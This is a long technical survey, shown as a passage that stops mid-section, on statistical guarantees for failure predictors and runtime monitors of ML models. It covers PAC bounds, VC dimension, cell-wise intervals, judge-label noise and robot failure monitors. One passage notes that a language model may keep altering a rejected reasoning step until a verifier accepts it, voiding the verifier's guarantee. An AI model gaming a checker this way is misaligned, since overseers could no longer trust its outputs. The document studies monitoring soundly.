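# Statistical guarantees for learning where a model fails

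## What a failure predictor is and what could be guaranteed about it

A failure predictor is a model that estimates whether another model, called the base model, will fail. The base model might be an image classifier, a robot's control policy or a chatbot. To build the predictor, engineers run the base model on many inputs, record which outputs failed, and train a classifier on that record. People who evaluate language models call the predictor an "assessor", which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines as an external model that predicts a system's performance on individual tasks from features of those tasks. Engineers who work on cars, aircraft and robots call it a safety monitor or runtime monitor.

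*100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes earlier work in which a small model screened out almost half of a much larger language model's failures before anyone ran the larger model. But the small model is also learned and makes mistakes, so how far to trust it depends on what it is used for and what can be proved about those mistakes.

### The setup

Sammut (2025), in *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees*, starts from a fixed classifier f and a distribution P that generates inputs X with their true labels Y. A failure is the event that f(X) differs from Y. For base models that do something other than classify, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure more generally as any violation of a specification of the desired behaviour. The failure predictor learns from n inputs on which the base model has been tested, each marked as a failure or a success. In use,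 it receives the input, and perhaps the base model's output or internal state. It never receives the true answer, because anyone who had that would not need the base model (*100 instances is all you need*).

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) studies a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. A flight simulator generates each image from two numbers, the glide slope angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles), and the network fails if it misses the runway. If the same pair of numbers always gives the same outcome, the failure region is the set of pairs on which the network fails, and an engineer can shade it on a two-dimensional plot. The failure rate is the probability of that region under the operating distribution. In the paper,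 this distribution centres the angle on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree and makes short distances more likely. A large failure region at angles that pilots almost never fly therefore adds very little to the failure rate.

Often the same input can end either way. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, saved the complete state of simulated robots in the middle of a task and restarted from each saved state several times, with small random disturbances to the arm's motion. From one and the same state, some restarts succeeded and others failed. "The base model fails on x" is then neither true nor false, and the error function takes its place:

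η(x) = Pr(the base model fails | the input is x).

The failure region is then the set of inputs where η(x) is at least τ, a threshold the user has to choose. Deterministic failure is the special case in which η takes only the values 0 and 1. Failure can also appear random because the recorded input leaves out something that affects it. For example, if fog varied but only angle and distance were recorded, the model would sometimes fail and sometimes succeed at the same angle and distance.

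### Maps and monitors

Moss and colleagues wanted to characterise every failure region of the runway detector so that developers could work on its weaknesses. A failure predictor used this way is a map of failures, and it has to be right in each part of the input space, including parts that few real inputs reach, because readers will look up particular places on it. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017) tests a learned classifier region by region. The classifier predicts whether a system can reach a bad state from its current one, and the test draws a separate sample from each of many small sub-regions and counts the errors. Over most of the state space, the classifier was right every time. Its errors were concentrated in a few regions, which a single overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

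A runtime monitor has an easier job in one respect, because it only has to be right often enough on the inputs that arrive. But it also has to warn of a failure before it happens, which some monitors do not attempt. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for example, presents a monitor called Sentinel that detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

A failure monitor can score well just by tracking how long a run has lasted. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared FIPER, a robot failure monitor, with a clock that had no sensors and raised an alarm once a run had lasted long enough. On a task called PushT, the clock reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone) of 0.971, against 0.712 for FIPER. The clock did well because successful runs stop when they succeed, while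 every failed test run on this task continued to the time limit. Among runs still going a quarter of the way to the limit, FIPER scored 0.533, where guessing scores 0.5.

The usefulness of an early alarm depends on the response to it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 66 failed runs by one robot policy and found 14 with a moment from which carrying on still had an estimated 50% or better chance of success. The number rose to 34 when a scripted recovery manoeuvre was also an option, so whether an alarm comes too late depends on the remedy as well as on the robot. They also found that if the only response is to stop and start the task again, even a hypothetical detector that recognised every failure at the first step could raise false alarms on only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs before the needless restarts outweighed the benefit of stopping failures early.

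### Measuring the mistakes

Suppose a failure predictor gives each of 1,000 inputs a high, medium or low score, and the base model fails on 50 of them.

| Score | Base model failed | Base model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 19 |
| Medium | 10 | 76 |
| Low | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

If the alarm sounds on high and medium scores, the miss rate, which is the share of true failures without an alarm, is 10 of 50, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successes with an alarm, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true failures, 40 of 135, or about 30%. If the alarm sounds only on high scores, the miss rate doubles to 40%, the false-alarm rate drops to 2% and precision rises to 61%. Precision also falls as failures become rarer, even if the predictor stays the same. Plain accuracy is nearly useless here because a predictor that never raised an alarm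 would be right on 95% of the inputs.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe it as the probability that a valid input gets a lower rejection score than an invalid one. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of a failure and a success. The failure has the higher score in 87% of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.87. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores. This is why Sammut objects that a score can do well on such averages without any guarantee about its distance from η(x).

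### Three scopes of guarantee

All these figures describe one test set. A guarantee is a claim about inputs nobody has tested yet, and how useful it is depends on which inputs it covers. *Identifying Regions of Trusted Predictions*, by Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and colleagues, defines three scopes for such a guarantee. The definitions apply to any yes-or-no label, including whether a model fails. For each input, the predictor outputs "fails", "succeeds", or both, and outputting both amounts to abstaining. The output is valid if it contains the true outcome.

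Domain-wide validity at 95% means that a new input from the operating distribution gets a valid output with probability at least 0.95. For the runway detector, this means that over many landings the predictor will be wrong on no more than about one in twenty. The same bound need not hold for any particular kind of landing. Only about 2.3% of approaches in the distribution that Moss and colleagues used are steeper than 4 degrees, so the predictor could be wrong about every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

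Region-wise validity requires the same 95% to hold on inputs inside a named region, such as the steep approaches, so it needs data from that region. Sammut divides the input space into cells and puts an interval around the share of failures observed in each one. With N labelled inputs in a cell, the interval extends √(ln(2/α)/2N) to either side and misses the true share with probability at most α. A margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence requires N = 738. Collecting that many steep approaches from ordinary operation would take some 32,000 landings, but a simulator can sample the region directly.

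Point-wise validity holds at each single input. Somebody on one particular approach would want this guarantee, and people need it to read a map point by point. Where failure is random, a definite verdict cannot always meet this standard, because at an input with η(x) = 0.5, both "fails" and "succeeds" are wrong half the time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore also let the predictor output an interval of probabilities, which is valid at x if it contains η(x). With continuous inputs, a sample will almost never contain the exact input x, so useful point-wise intervals require some assumption about how η behaves between the observed points.

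Validity alone is easy to guarantee at any scope, because a predictor that always abstains is never wrong. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the same extreme for monitors, where a network is safe but performs badly if its monitor warns on every input. Users should ask for both of the guarantees it proposes, one on the confidence in the monitor's verdict on an input and the other on the probability that a future input will get a confident verdict.

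A failure predictor's error depends on two random draws, the training sample and the new input. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee treats them separately. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the predictor's average error on new inputs is at most ε. If δ is 5%, up to one in twenty teams that follow the same procedure may end up with a predictor that breaks the bound, and it will keep breaking the bound for as long as they use it. Conformal methods, which set thresholds from ranked held-out scores, usually give one probability over both draws together. A joint 95% guarantee would hold even if nineteen teams in twenty had a perfect predictor and the twentieth had one that was always wrong. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also separate out a third source of randomness, the outcome at a fixed input. All of these guarantees require the new inputs to come from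 the same distribution as the sample.

### Unusual inputs and failing inputs

Failures take effort to collect, so many monitors are built without them and instead flag inputs that look unlike the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this solves a different problem from predicting failures. They brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and showed them to a trained network. The network still recognised a cat in a picture that was plainly unusual after being brightened by a factor of four, but it misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog from the ordinary test set.

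Guérin and colleagues then measured how well a perfect detector of unusual inputs would predict failures, which they could do because they knew which images were unusual. When the unusual images showed classes the network had never learned, every alarm was correct, since the network could not classify these images correctly. But in most of the 18 experiments of this kind, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. With altered images and adversarial attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors, and many of its alarms were for inputs that the network handled correctly.

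*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) observes that many out-of-distribution detectors measure whether an input produces atypical internal representations or unconfident predictions. These properties need not coincide with being out of distribution, let alone with failure. The failure region is also specific to one base model, so retraining the network moves it even when the training data are the same.

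### Where failure labels come from

For an image classifier, the failure label comes from comparing the output with a known answer. In a simulator, it can come from a crash or a missed deadline. All the failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded were runs that reached a limit of 220 steps. In other tasks, a person has to decide what counts as failure. Ferreira and colleagues note that a network that predicts a steering angle is always off by some amount, so someone has to choose how large an error counts as failure. They add that some perception errors, such as mistaking a tree for a street lamp, might not affect the vehicle, while missing a pedestrian could be catastrophic. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) takes its labels from when a human operator stepped in, so they reflect the operator's sense of risk more than failure itself.

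When an automatic criterion defines failure, a predictor that uses the same measurement is partly predicting the definition. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests monitors that check language model training for signs of collapse. In one test, a threshold on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, determined the label for 38 of the 100 failures. The comparison therefore excludes monitors that use KL divergence.

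For open-ended text, the label increasingly comes from another language model acting as judge. Models can also label when a failure happened. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measures how early its robot alarms are by comparing them with the moment of failure that GPT-5.2 annotated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows how a judge's errors affect the share of answers it accepts. If the true share of correct answers is θ, and the judge accepts a share q₁ of correct answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones, it accepts a share θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) of all answers.

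Errors in the judge's labels can be serious when failures are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Given 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, this judge would mark 35 wrong answers and 95 correct ones as failures. The measured failure rate would be 13% when the true rate is 5%, and nearly three quarters of the answers labeled as failures in the training set would be correct. A failure predictor that fitted these labels perfectly would mostly have learned to predict the judge's mistakes.

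Sampling more tasks reduces variance but does not remove the judge's systematic distortion (*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, 2026). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's two error rates on a small hand-labelled set and adjusts the failure-rate threshold to match. If the hand labels are wrong, according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), these estimates describe the judge's agreement with the annotator and not with the truth. Benchmark answers can also be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found label errors widespread enough to hide real model failures.

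Correcting the overall failure rate may be enough for somebody who only wants that rate. It does much less for a failure map, because it doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and wrong labels tend to cluster. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports on a judge that checks answers for required elements. The judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements but rejected only 0.1% of present ones, and five of its 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A failure map trained on those verdicts would be most likely to have gaps around those five lines, and no guarantee computed from the same verdicts would reveal them.

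## Average-case bounds on a learned failure predictor

A PAC guarantee for a failure predictor uses the same mathematics as one for any other classifier. Engineers fix a set H of candidate predictors, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, before they see the failure and success labels on m independently drawn inputs. They then pick a candidate that agrees with the labels. The bound gives the m they need for a chosen error rate ε and confidence 1 − δ. An error can be a missed failure or a false alarm.

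### How many labelled inputs it takes

Suppose H is finite and contains a predictor that is right on every input, which is called the realizable case. A bad candidate, with an error rate above ε, agrees with all m marks with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the probability that even one of them agrees with every mark is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

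m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) proves the same bound for verifiers, failure predictors that point to the first faulty step in a language model's reasoning.

A set of 2^100 candidates, as many as 100 bits can describe, has ln|H| = 69.3. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0 and m is about 7,230. If the base model fails on 5% of inputs, a sample of that size contains about 360 failures. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 inputs and dividing δ by 100 adds 460, but halving ε doubles the total.

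Often no candidate fits perfectly, because failure is partly random or because no candidate in H matches the shape of the failure region. For this agnostic case, *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) shows that the gap between a candidate's true error rate and its error rate on the sample is at most √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2m)) for all candidates at once. Keeping the gap to 0.01 in the same example takes about 361,600 inputs, fifty times as many as when a candidate fits perfectly.

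Most classifiers have real-valued parameters, so H is infinite and ln|H| is useless. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension replaces it. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of marking them as failures and successes, some candidate in the class produces exactly those marks. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For the runway detector, the candidate failure regions might be axis-aligned rectangles in the plane of angle and distance. These rectangles can shatter four points in a diamond, but not five points, because any rectangle around the leftmost, rightmost, top and bottom points also contains the remaining one. Their VC dimension is therefore 4. A textbook chapter, *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, works through this case and others, such as half-planes, whose VC dimension is 3.

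The chapter then shows why a finite dimension d is enough. On m inputs, with m at least d, the candidates can produce at most (em/d)^d different sets of marks, which for large m is far fewer than the 2^m conceivable ones. The proof uses an imaginary second sample of the same size. A bad candidate that fits the first sample perfectly will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second. But if all 2m inputs are split at random into two equal halves, the chance that all those mistakes land in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). Only the marks on these 2m inputs matter, so the number of distinct candidates is finite again and the earlier counting argument works. In the realizable case, it gives an m of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, and any learner needs at least order d/ε inputs in the worst case. In the agnostic case, m is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

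*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a version of the bound with explicit constants, (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + d ln(40/ε)). At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 18,800 inputs for the rectangles and about 417,000 for d = 100. The second figure is enough for any class of 2^100 candidates, since its VC dimension is at most 100, but counting the candidates gave a bound about 58 times smaller.

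### Predicting failures and correcting them

If the base model f chooses between two labels, learning where it fails is the same problem as learning the task. Let each h in H be a possible true labelling. If h is the truth, f fails on the set {x : f(x) ≠ h(x)}. On any finite set of inputs, comparing a labelling with f marks the inputs where f fails, and flipping f's labels on those inputs recovers the labelling. There are therefore as many sets of failure marks as labellings, so the class of failure sets has the same VC dimension as H. The textbook chapter proves this for f in H, but the same argument works for any fixed f.

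Any failure predictor g defines a new classifier that keeps f's label where g outputs "succeeds" and flips it where g outputs "fails". The new label is correct whenever g is right about the input, and wrong whenever g is wrong, because the classifier has then either kept a wrong label or flipped a correct one. The new classifier and g therefore also have the same error rate.

In the worst case, learning the failure region takes as many examples as learning the task from scratch, even when f is good. The proof of the d/ε lower bound puts all but 8ε of the probability on one input whose label the learner knows, and coin flips set the labels of the other inputs. When ε is 1%, a base model that gets the known input right fails on only about 4% of inputs, but learning where it fails to within 1% error still takes on the order of d/ε examples.

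A predictor whose error rate is below f's failure rate can therefore also be used to reduce f's failures. In the earlier table of 1,000 inputs and 50 failures, an alarm raised only on high scores misses 20 failures and gives 19 false alarms. Flipping f's label at each alarm would cut its failures from 50 to 39. If medium scores also raise the alarm, the predictor makes 105 errors, and flipping would increase the failures from 50 to 105. Flipping reduces failures exactly when more than half of the alarms are correct.

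The reduction applies only to predictors with lower overall error than never raising an alarm, which is hard to achieve when failures are uncommon. A monitor that catches 80% of failures with a precision of 30% has higher overall error than that, but it may still be well worth having, and the reduction does not imply that its builders could have trained a better base model.

*Multiaccuracy* (2018) carries out the repair in practice. It audits a black-box classifier by training a simple learner, such as ridge regression or a decision tree, to predict the classifier's errors from a small labelled sample, then uses the result to update the classifier.

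### Many labels, and failures that are not labels

With a thousand possible labels, knowing that f is wrong still leaves 999 candidates for the right answer, so the failure region can be much simpler than the task. For instance, when Guérin and colleagues showed a network images from classes it had never learned, a predictor only had to recognise that the image was unfamiliar, while repairing the error would have required naming the new class.

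The failure set can also be harder to learn than the task itself. The graph dimension of H is the largest VC dimension that the failure sets can have over all choices of f. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) shows that with k labels, the graph dimension determines the number of examples needed for the task up to a factor of order ln(k)ln(1/ε). With few labels, the worst failure sets are therefore about as hard to learn as the task. This no longer holds with infinitely many labels, because some tasks are learnable even though their graph dimension is infinite (*Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) attributes the observation to Natarajan). Suppose the correct answer is a complete description of an unknown finite set A for every input in A, and "none" for every other input. A single example from A is enough to learn the task. But a base model that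 always answers "none" fails exactly on A, and a learner who sees only whether each answer is right or wrong has to learn an arbitrary finite set, which no fixed sample size can guarantee.

*Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024) studies learners that guess one of K labels for each input and find out only whether the guess was right. An earlier bound on the number of examples needed was of order Kd/ε², where d is now the Natarajan dimension, another extension of the VC dimension to many labels. The paper's bound is of order (K⁹ + 1/ε²)d, leaving out logarithmic factors, so the penalty for not seeing the correct labels disappears when ε is small enough. With ten labels, ε must be below about 0.00003. These learners also choose their guesses, whereas a failure predictor's training data show only whether the one answer the base model gave was right.

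*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) trains a predictor that takes a window of recent observations from a robot running a fixed policy and outputs whether the robot will fail. PAC bounds apply to this predictor, but the independent examples are whole environments, so a thousand camera frames from one environment count as one example. A predicted crash has no label to correct, so the prediction alone does not supply a motor command that would avoid the crash. The complexity of the failure region depends on the policy and the physics as much as on the task.

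Checking can also be computationally easier than correcting. Balcan and colleagues use a logic puzzle with exactly one solution, where a program can check a proposed solution quickly but, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient program can find it. In another case they describe, each problem has one accepted solution, each step has only a few possible continuations, and the verifier rejects every wrong one. A program can then find the solution by trying the continuations at each step and keeping the one the verifier accepts, so checking and correcting are again equivalent.

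### Predictors that know more than the base model

With two labels, the predictor's error rate equals that of the flipped classifier, even when the predictor has more data, inputs or computing power. These extra resources explain how a predictor could be accurate enough to repair the base model.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for base models that output a probability p(x). That probability already implies an estimate of the model's loss. If the loss is the squared difference between p(x) and the outcome, the estimate is p(x)(1 − p(x)). A separate loss predictor's advantage is the amount by which its estimates of the loss have a lower mean squared error than this self-estimate. The theorem connects the advantage to multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be right on average within many overlapping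 groups of inputs as well as overall. An advantage of α reveals a multicalibration violation of at least α/2, which engineers can use to improve the base model. Conversely, a violation of size β, weighted by how much the outcome changes the loss, yields an advantage of at least β², so a violation of 0.01 guarantees an advantage of only 0.0001.

The weighting matters because a model's loss can be perfectly predictable even when the model is useless. For example, a model that outputs 50% for everything has a squared loss of exactly 1/4 whatever the outcome.

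Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two tabular datasets, one about credit default and one about bank marketing. Across six kinds of base model and four kinds of loss predictor, the loss predictor's advantage grew with the base model's calibration error. Logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks were well calibrated, and the advantage was negligible, even within subgroups. Two datasets are limited evidence, but the result suggests that a failure predictor with the same inputs as a well-calibrated model will add little.

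*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reaches a compatible result for models that abstain when unsure. Rescaling a model's confidence rarely changes which inputs it ranks as riskiest, and in the paper's experiments only methods that used richer features improved the ranking much.

A failure predictor is more promising when it has information the base model lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a model for reading X-rays and also has doctors' notes and patients' histories. Another large model's representation of the input can also help. The base model's own internal activations are less promising, since a predictor with enough computing power could reconstruct them from the input. If the predictor's advantage comes from extra labelled data, engineers who can retrain the base model should consider using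 the data for that instead.

### Bounds from a fresh test set

The bounds so far are uniform, meaning that they cover every candidate in H at once, whichever one training picks. For large neural networks they are usually vacuous. With a VC dimension of one million and δ = 0.05, the formula with explicit constants does not guarantee an error rate below 100% until the sample passes 18 million inputs. In the survey *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022), general upper and lower bounds on the required sample size at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 differ by a factor of roughly a million. Some bounds computed from training data do better. Langford reports one that stayed informative on every dataset in a comparison, and PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a weighted mixture of predictors, can be useful for neural networks.

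A fresh test set avoids the problem. Once g is fixed, it errs on each new labelled input independently with probability equal to its true error rate, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound on that rate is the largest value at which seeing this few errors or fewer has probability at least δ. With no errors in m inputs, the bound is at most ln(1/δ)/m. Three hundred inputs without an error are enough for the 1% error bound at 95% confidence that required 7,230 inputs above, although if the model fails on 5% of inputs, only about 15 of the 300 would be failures. The bound does not depend on g's architecture, training method or number of parameters. Langford points out that the only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution.

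Real predictors make mistakes, which raises the bound. If the earlier table were a fresh test set, its 39 errors in 1,000 inputs would give an upper bound of about 5.1%, which does not rule out the 5% error rate of a predictor that never raises an alarm. The test inputs must also play no part in choosing g. If a team tries twenty predictors on the same 300 inputs and keeps one that makes no mistakes, it is choosing from a finite class, and the bound doubles to 2%. Test inputs also cannot be used for training. Langford calls this a serious drawback because, for some problems, the extra examples would have made the difference between guessing and perfect prediction.

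Uniform bounds and test-set bounds both limit the probability that g is wrong on a random input, but not where its errors lie. The errors can gather in one place, as with the steep landing approaches, so g's error rate inside a region that receives a share r of the inputs can be as high as ε/r. If ε is 1%, g might be wrong on 10% of the inputs in a region that receives a tenth of them. Even if g makes no errors on a test set of 300 inputs, it could still be wrong throughout a small region, since there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 falls in a given region that receives one input in a thousand. These bounds also don't limit the miss rate when failures are rare, because a predictor that never raises an alarm can meet them.

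### Monitors with a PAC guarantee

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues state the guarantee they want for a monitored network as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ. Their proposed monitor records the network's internal features on past inputs, clusters similar ones and draws a box around each cluster. Each box represents either correct decisions or mistakes, and the monitor classifies a new input by the box it falls into. For each box, they would bound the probability of a wrong classification, using a PAC analysis or a similar inequality. A separate bound of the same form would cover whether future inputs land in the boxes. They leave it to future work to combine these into one bound over the operating distribution.

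A crude combination would split δ evenly among the boxes and apply the test-set bound to each. With 100 boxes and a total δ of 5%, each box gets a δ of 0.05%, and an error bound of 1% then takes 760 test inputs without a mistake in every box, or 76,000 altogether. An overall bound of 1% takes only 300 inputs, but it does not guarantee that the error is below 1% in each box. The test inputs have to be new. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using the known points inside a box, but the test-set bound does not apply to those points if they determined where the box was placed. They acknowledge that a guarantee of this form is weaker than a proof that failures never happen, which they consider infeasible because the environment is uncertain.

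Later monitors come with PAC guarantees on other quantities. *ProbGuard* (2025), which monitors language-model agents, learns the probabilities with which an agent moves between abstract states and uses them to compute the probability that a safety property will hold. The theorem bounds the error in that probability by ε with confidence 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, which may not be true if the agent acts on something the states leave out.

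*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) checks a learned function that is supposed to certify that a system stays safe. If the function meets the condition for certifying safety, the probability of any alarm during an episode is at most α, however long the episode lasts. This bounds the probability of a false alarm but not the miss rate.

Using a monitor can also invalidate its guarantee. Balcan and colleagues point out that when a verifier rejects a step, the language model may change the step and try again until something passes. The new reasoning no longer comes from the distribution on which the verifier was trained, so the bound does not cover it. They therefore study the stronger goal of a verifier that accepts no faulty solution on most problems, which is a step towards exact learning. If each training problem comes with only one random correct solution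 out of many, the number of examples needed grows in the worst case with |H| rather than ln|H|, which means around 10^30 examples for 2^100 candidates.

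## Pointwise maps and the Lipschitz assumption

To read a failure map point by point, an engineer needs an interval at every input x for η(x), the probability that the base model fails on x. Average-case bounds do not provide these intervals because they do not show where the predictor's errors lie. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that when failure is partly random, no method can provide narrow intervals without assumptions about the world, however many labelled inputs it uses. Engineers can get round this result either by estimating failure rates for groups of inputs instead of single inputs, or by assuming that η changes gradually from one input to the next.

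### Why more data does not narrow the interval

Barber considers any yes-or-no label, which here is whether the base model fails. A method receives n independent labelled inputs and outputs an interval for each new input. Whatever the distribution, the interval must contain η at a new random input with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is domain-wide, so it is weaker than a pointwise one. The theorem covers distributions in which no single input has positive probability, so a sample never contains the same input twice.

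The first step of the argument is that any such interval must also contain the outcome, a 0 or a 1, with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose the base model fails half the time on every input. Even with a million labels, a valid method can output the interval from 0.49 to 0.51 at most a fraction α of the time, because that interval contains neither 0 nor 1.

Two hypothetical cases show why. In the first, the model fails with probability 0.5 on every input. In the second, the input space is divided into cells so small that two sampled inputs almost never share one, and a coin toss for each cell has decided whether the model always or never fails there. The labels look like independent coin tosses in both cases, so no method can tell the cases apart. In the second case, η is 0 or 1 everywhere, and a valid interval must contain the correct value. The method must therefore output intervals that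 are just as wide in the first case.

Barber also calculates how wide they must be. If η equals t everywhere, with t between α and 1/2, the expected length is at least

1 − α/(2t).

For α = 5%, this bound is 0.95 when the model fails half the time, 0.875 when it fails 20% of the time and 0.5 when it fails 5% of the time. Below t = α, the bound becomes t/(2α), so a failure probability of 1% still requires an expected length of at least 0.1, ten times that probability. The bound does not depend on the sample size n. It is close to the best possible, because Barber constructs a valid method whose expected interval length approaches it as n grows, provided that some learning algorithm can estimate η accurately.

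If failure is deterministic, η is always 0 or 1 and the lower bound is zero. The bound can also be zero when the model fails on only a small share of inputs, which is worse. Suppose η is 0.5 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A method that outputs 0 for every input would be right on 95% of them but wrong on every input where the model ever fails.

The condition about repeated inputs matters in practice because engineers can often run a simulator or a chatbot many times on the same input. Repeats would distinguish the two worlds, since in the second world they always agree. The 738 labels needed for a margin of five points can then all come from runs on one prompt. Without a further assumption, though, those runs give no information about any other particular prompt.

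### Estimating failure rates by cell

Sammut lowers the resolution of the map by dividing the input space into cells and estimating the average of η over each cell. This average is the overall failure rate if there is only one cell, and η itself if every input has its own cell, in which case Barber's result applies. With an intermediate number of cells, many inputs land in the same cell even though none repeats, so the interval given earlier, the observed failure rate ± √(ln(2/α)/(2N)), is valid for a cell with N labels.

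Sammut turns this into a failure predictor by flagging a cell whenever the upper end of its interval reaches a threshold τ. If the cell's true failure rate is at least τ, the upper end falls below τ with probability at most α over the draw of the labelled sample, so the predictor flags the cell with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee does not limit false alarms. At α = 5%, a cell with no observed failures needs 185 labels to go unflagged when τ = 10%, and 18,445 when τ = 1%. The second number is so large mostly because the formula allows for as much random variation as if the failure rate were near 50%. With the exact binomial bound used for fresh test sets, the same cell would go unflagged after about 300 labels without a failure.

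Each interval's 95% confidence applies to that interval alone, so on a map with 100 cells, up to five intervals could be wrong on average. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) corrects for this on a map whose cells group inputs by the classifier's confidence. It splits the permitted error probability evenly among the cells, as with the boxes of Bensalem and colleagues' monitor, so that the confidence level applies to all the intervals together. With 100 cells and a margin of five points, the correction little more than doubles the labels needed per cell, from 738 to 1,659 by the simpler formula.

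A coarse map can still hide a failure region inside a cell. A failure rate of 5% could mean that the model fails one time in twenty throughout the cell, or that it always fails in one corner and nowhere else. Barber calls the average gap between η(x) and the mean of η over the cell containing x the "blur" of the map. To keep the blur small, Barber suggests training any estimator of η on half of the labelled data, grouping inputs into cells by their predicted failure probability, and using the other half to compute the intervals.

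Sammut's experiments on image classifiers follow a similar plan. A Gaussian mixture model, which is a clustering algorithm, groups images by the network's class probabilities. These are first sorted by size, so equally uncertain predictions of "cat" and "ship" can share a cell. A separate set of images then provides the failure rates. On ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, one network had an overall error rate of about 20%. The interval for its failure rate was 38.8% to 84.6% in one cell and 0 to 1.3% in another. If α was 5%, the formula implies about 35 labelled images in the first cell and at least 10,900 in the second, so the map is most precise where the network is reliable.

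The talk compares the cells with three heuristic scores, called Doctor, ODIN and Rel-U, that have no such guarantee. These are the AUROCs:

| Images | Base model | Cells | Doctor | ODIN | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
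| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.867 |
| ImageNet | ViT-Tiny-16 | 0.846 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.803 |
| ImageNet | ViT-Base-16 | 0.864 | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.829 |

The cells did slightly worse than Doctor in all six comparisons, by 0.004 to 0.019. Ties probably account for some of this, because all images in a cell get the same score. On another measure, the error rate among accepted images averaged over acceptance rates, the cells matched Doctor on CIFAR-10 and did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. So using cells to get the guarantee loses little ranking ability. But the guarantee applies to a group of images with similar confidence profiles, and such a group is hard to describe to someone deciding which kinds of picture to avoid.

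Cells can also be boxes in the input space, which are easier to describe. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents a way to find boxes in which, with high probability, at least a chosen share of the points produce a given output from a network. As with a fresh test set, a share of 99% can be supported by about 300 random points from the box if they all produce that output. Any exceptions, up to 1% of the points, could be anywhere in the box.

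### The Lipschitz learner

The other way round Barber's result is to assume that nearby inputs have similar failure probabilities. η is Lipschitz with constant λ if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ λ × the distance between x and x′.

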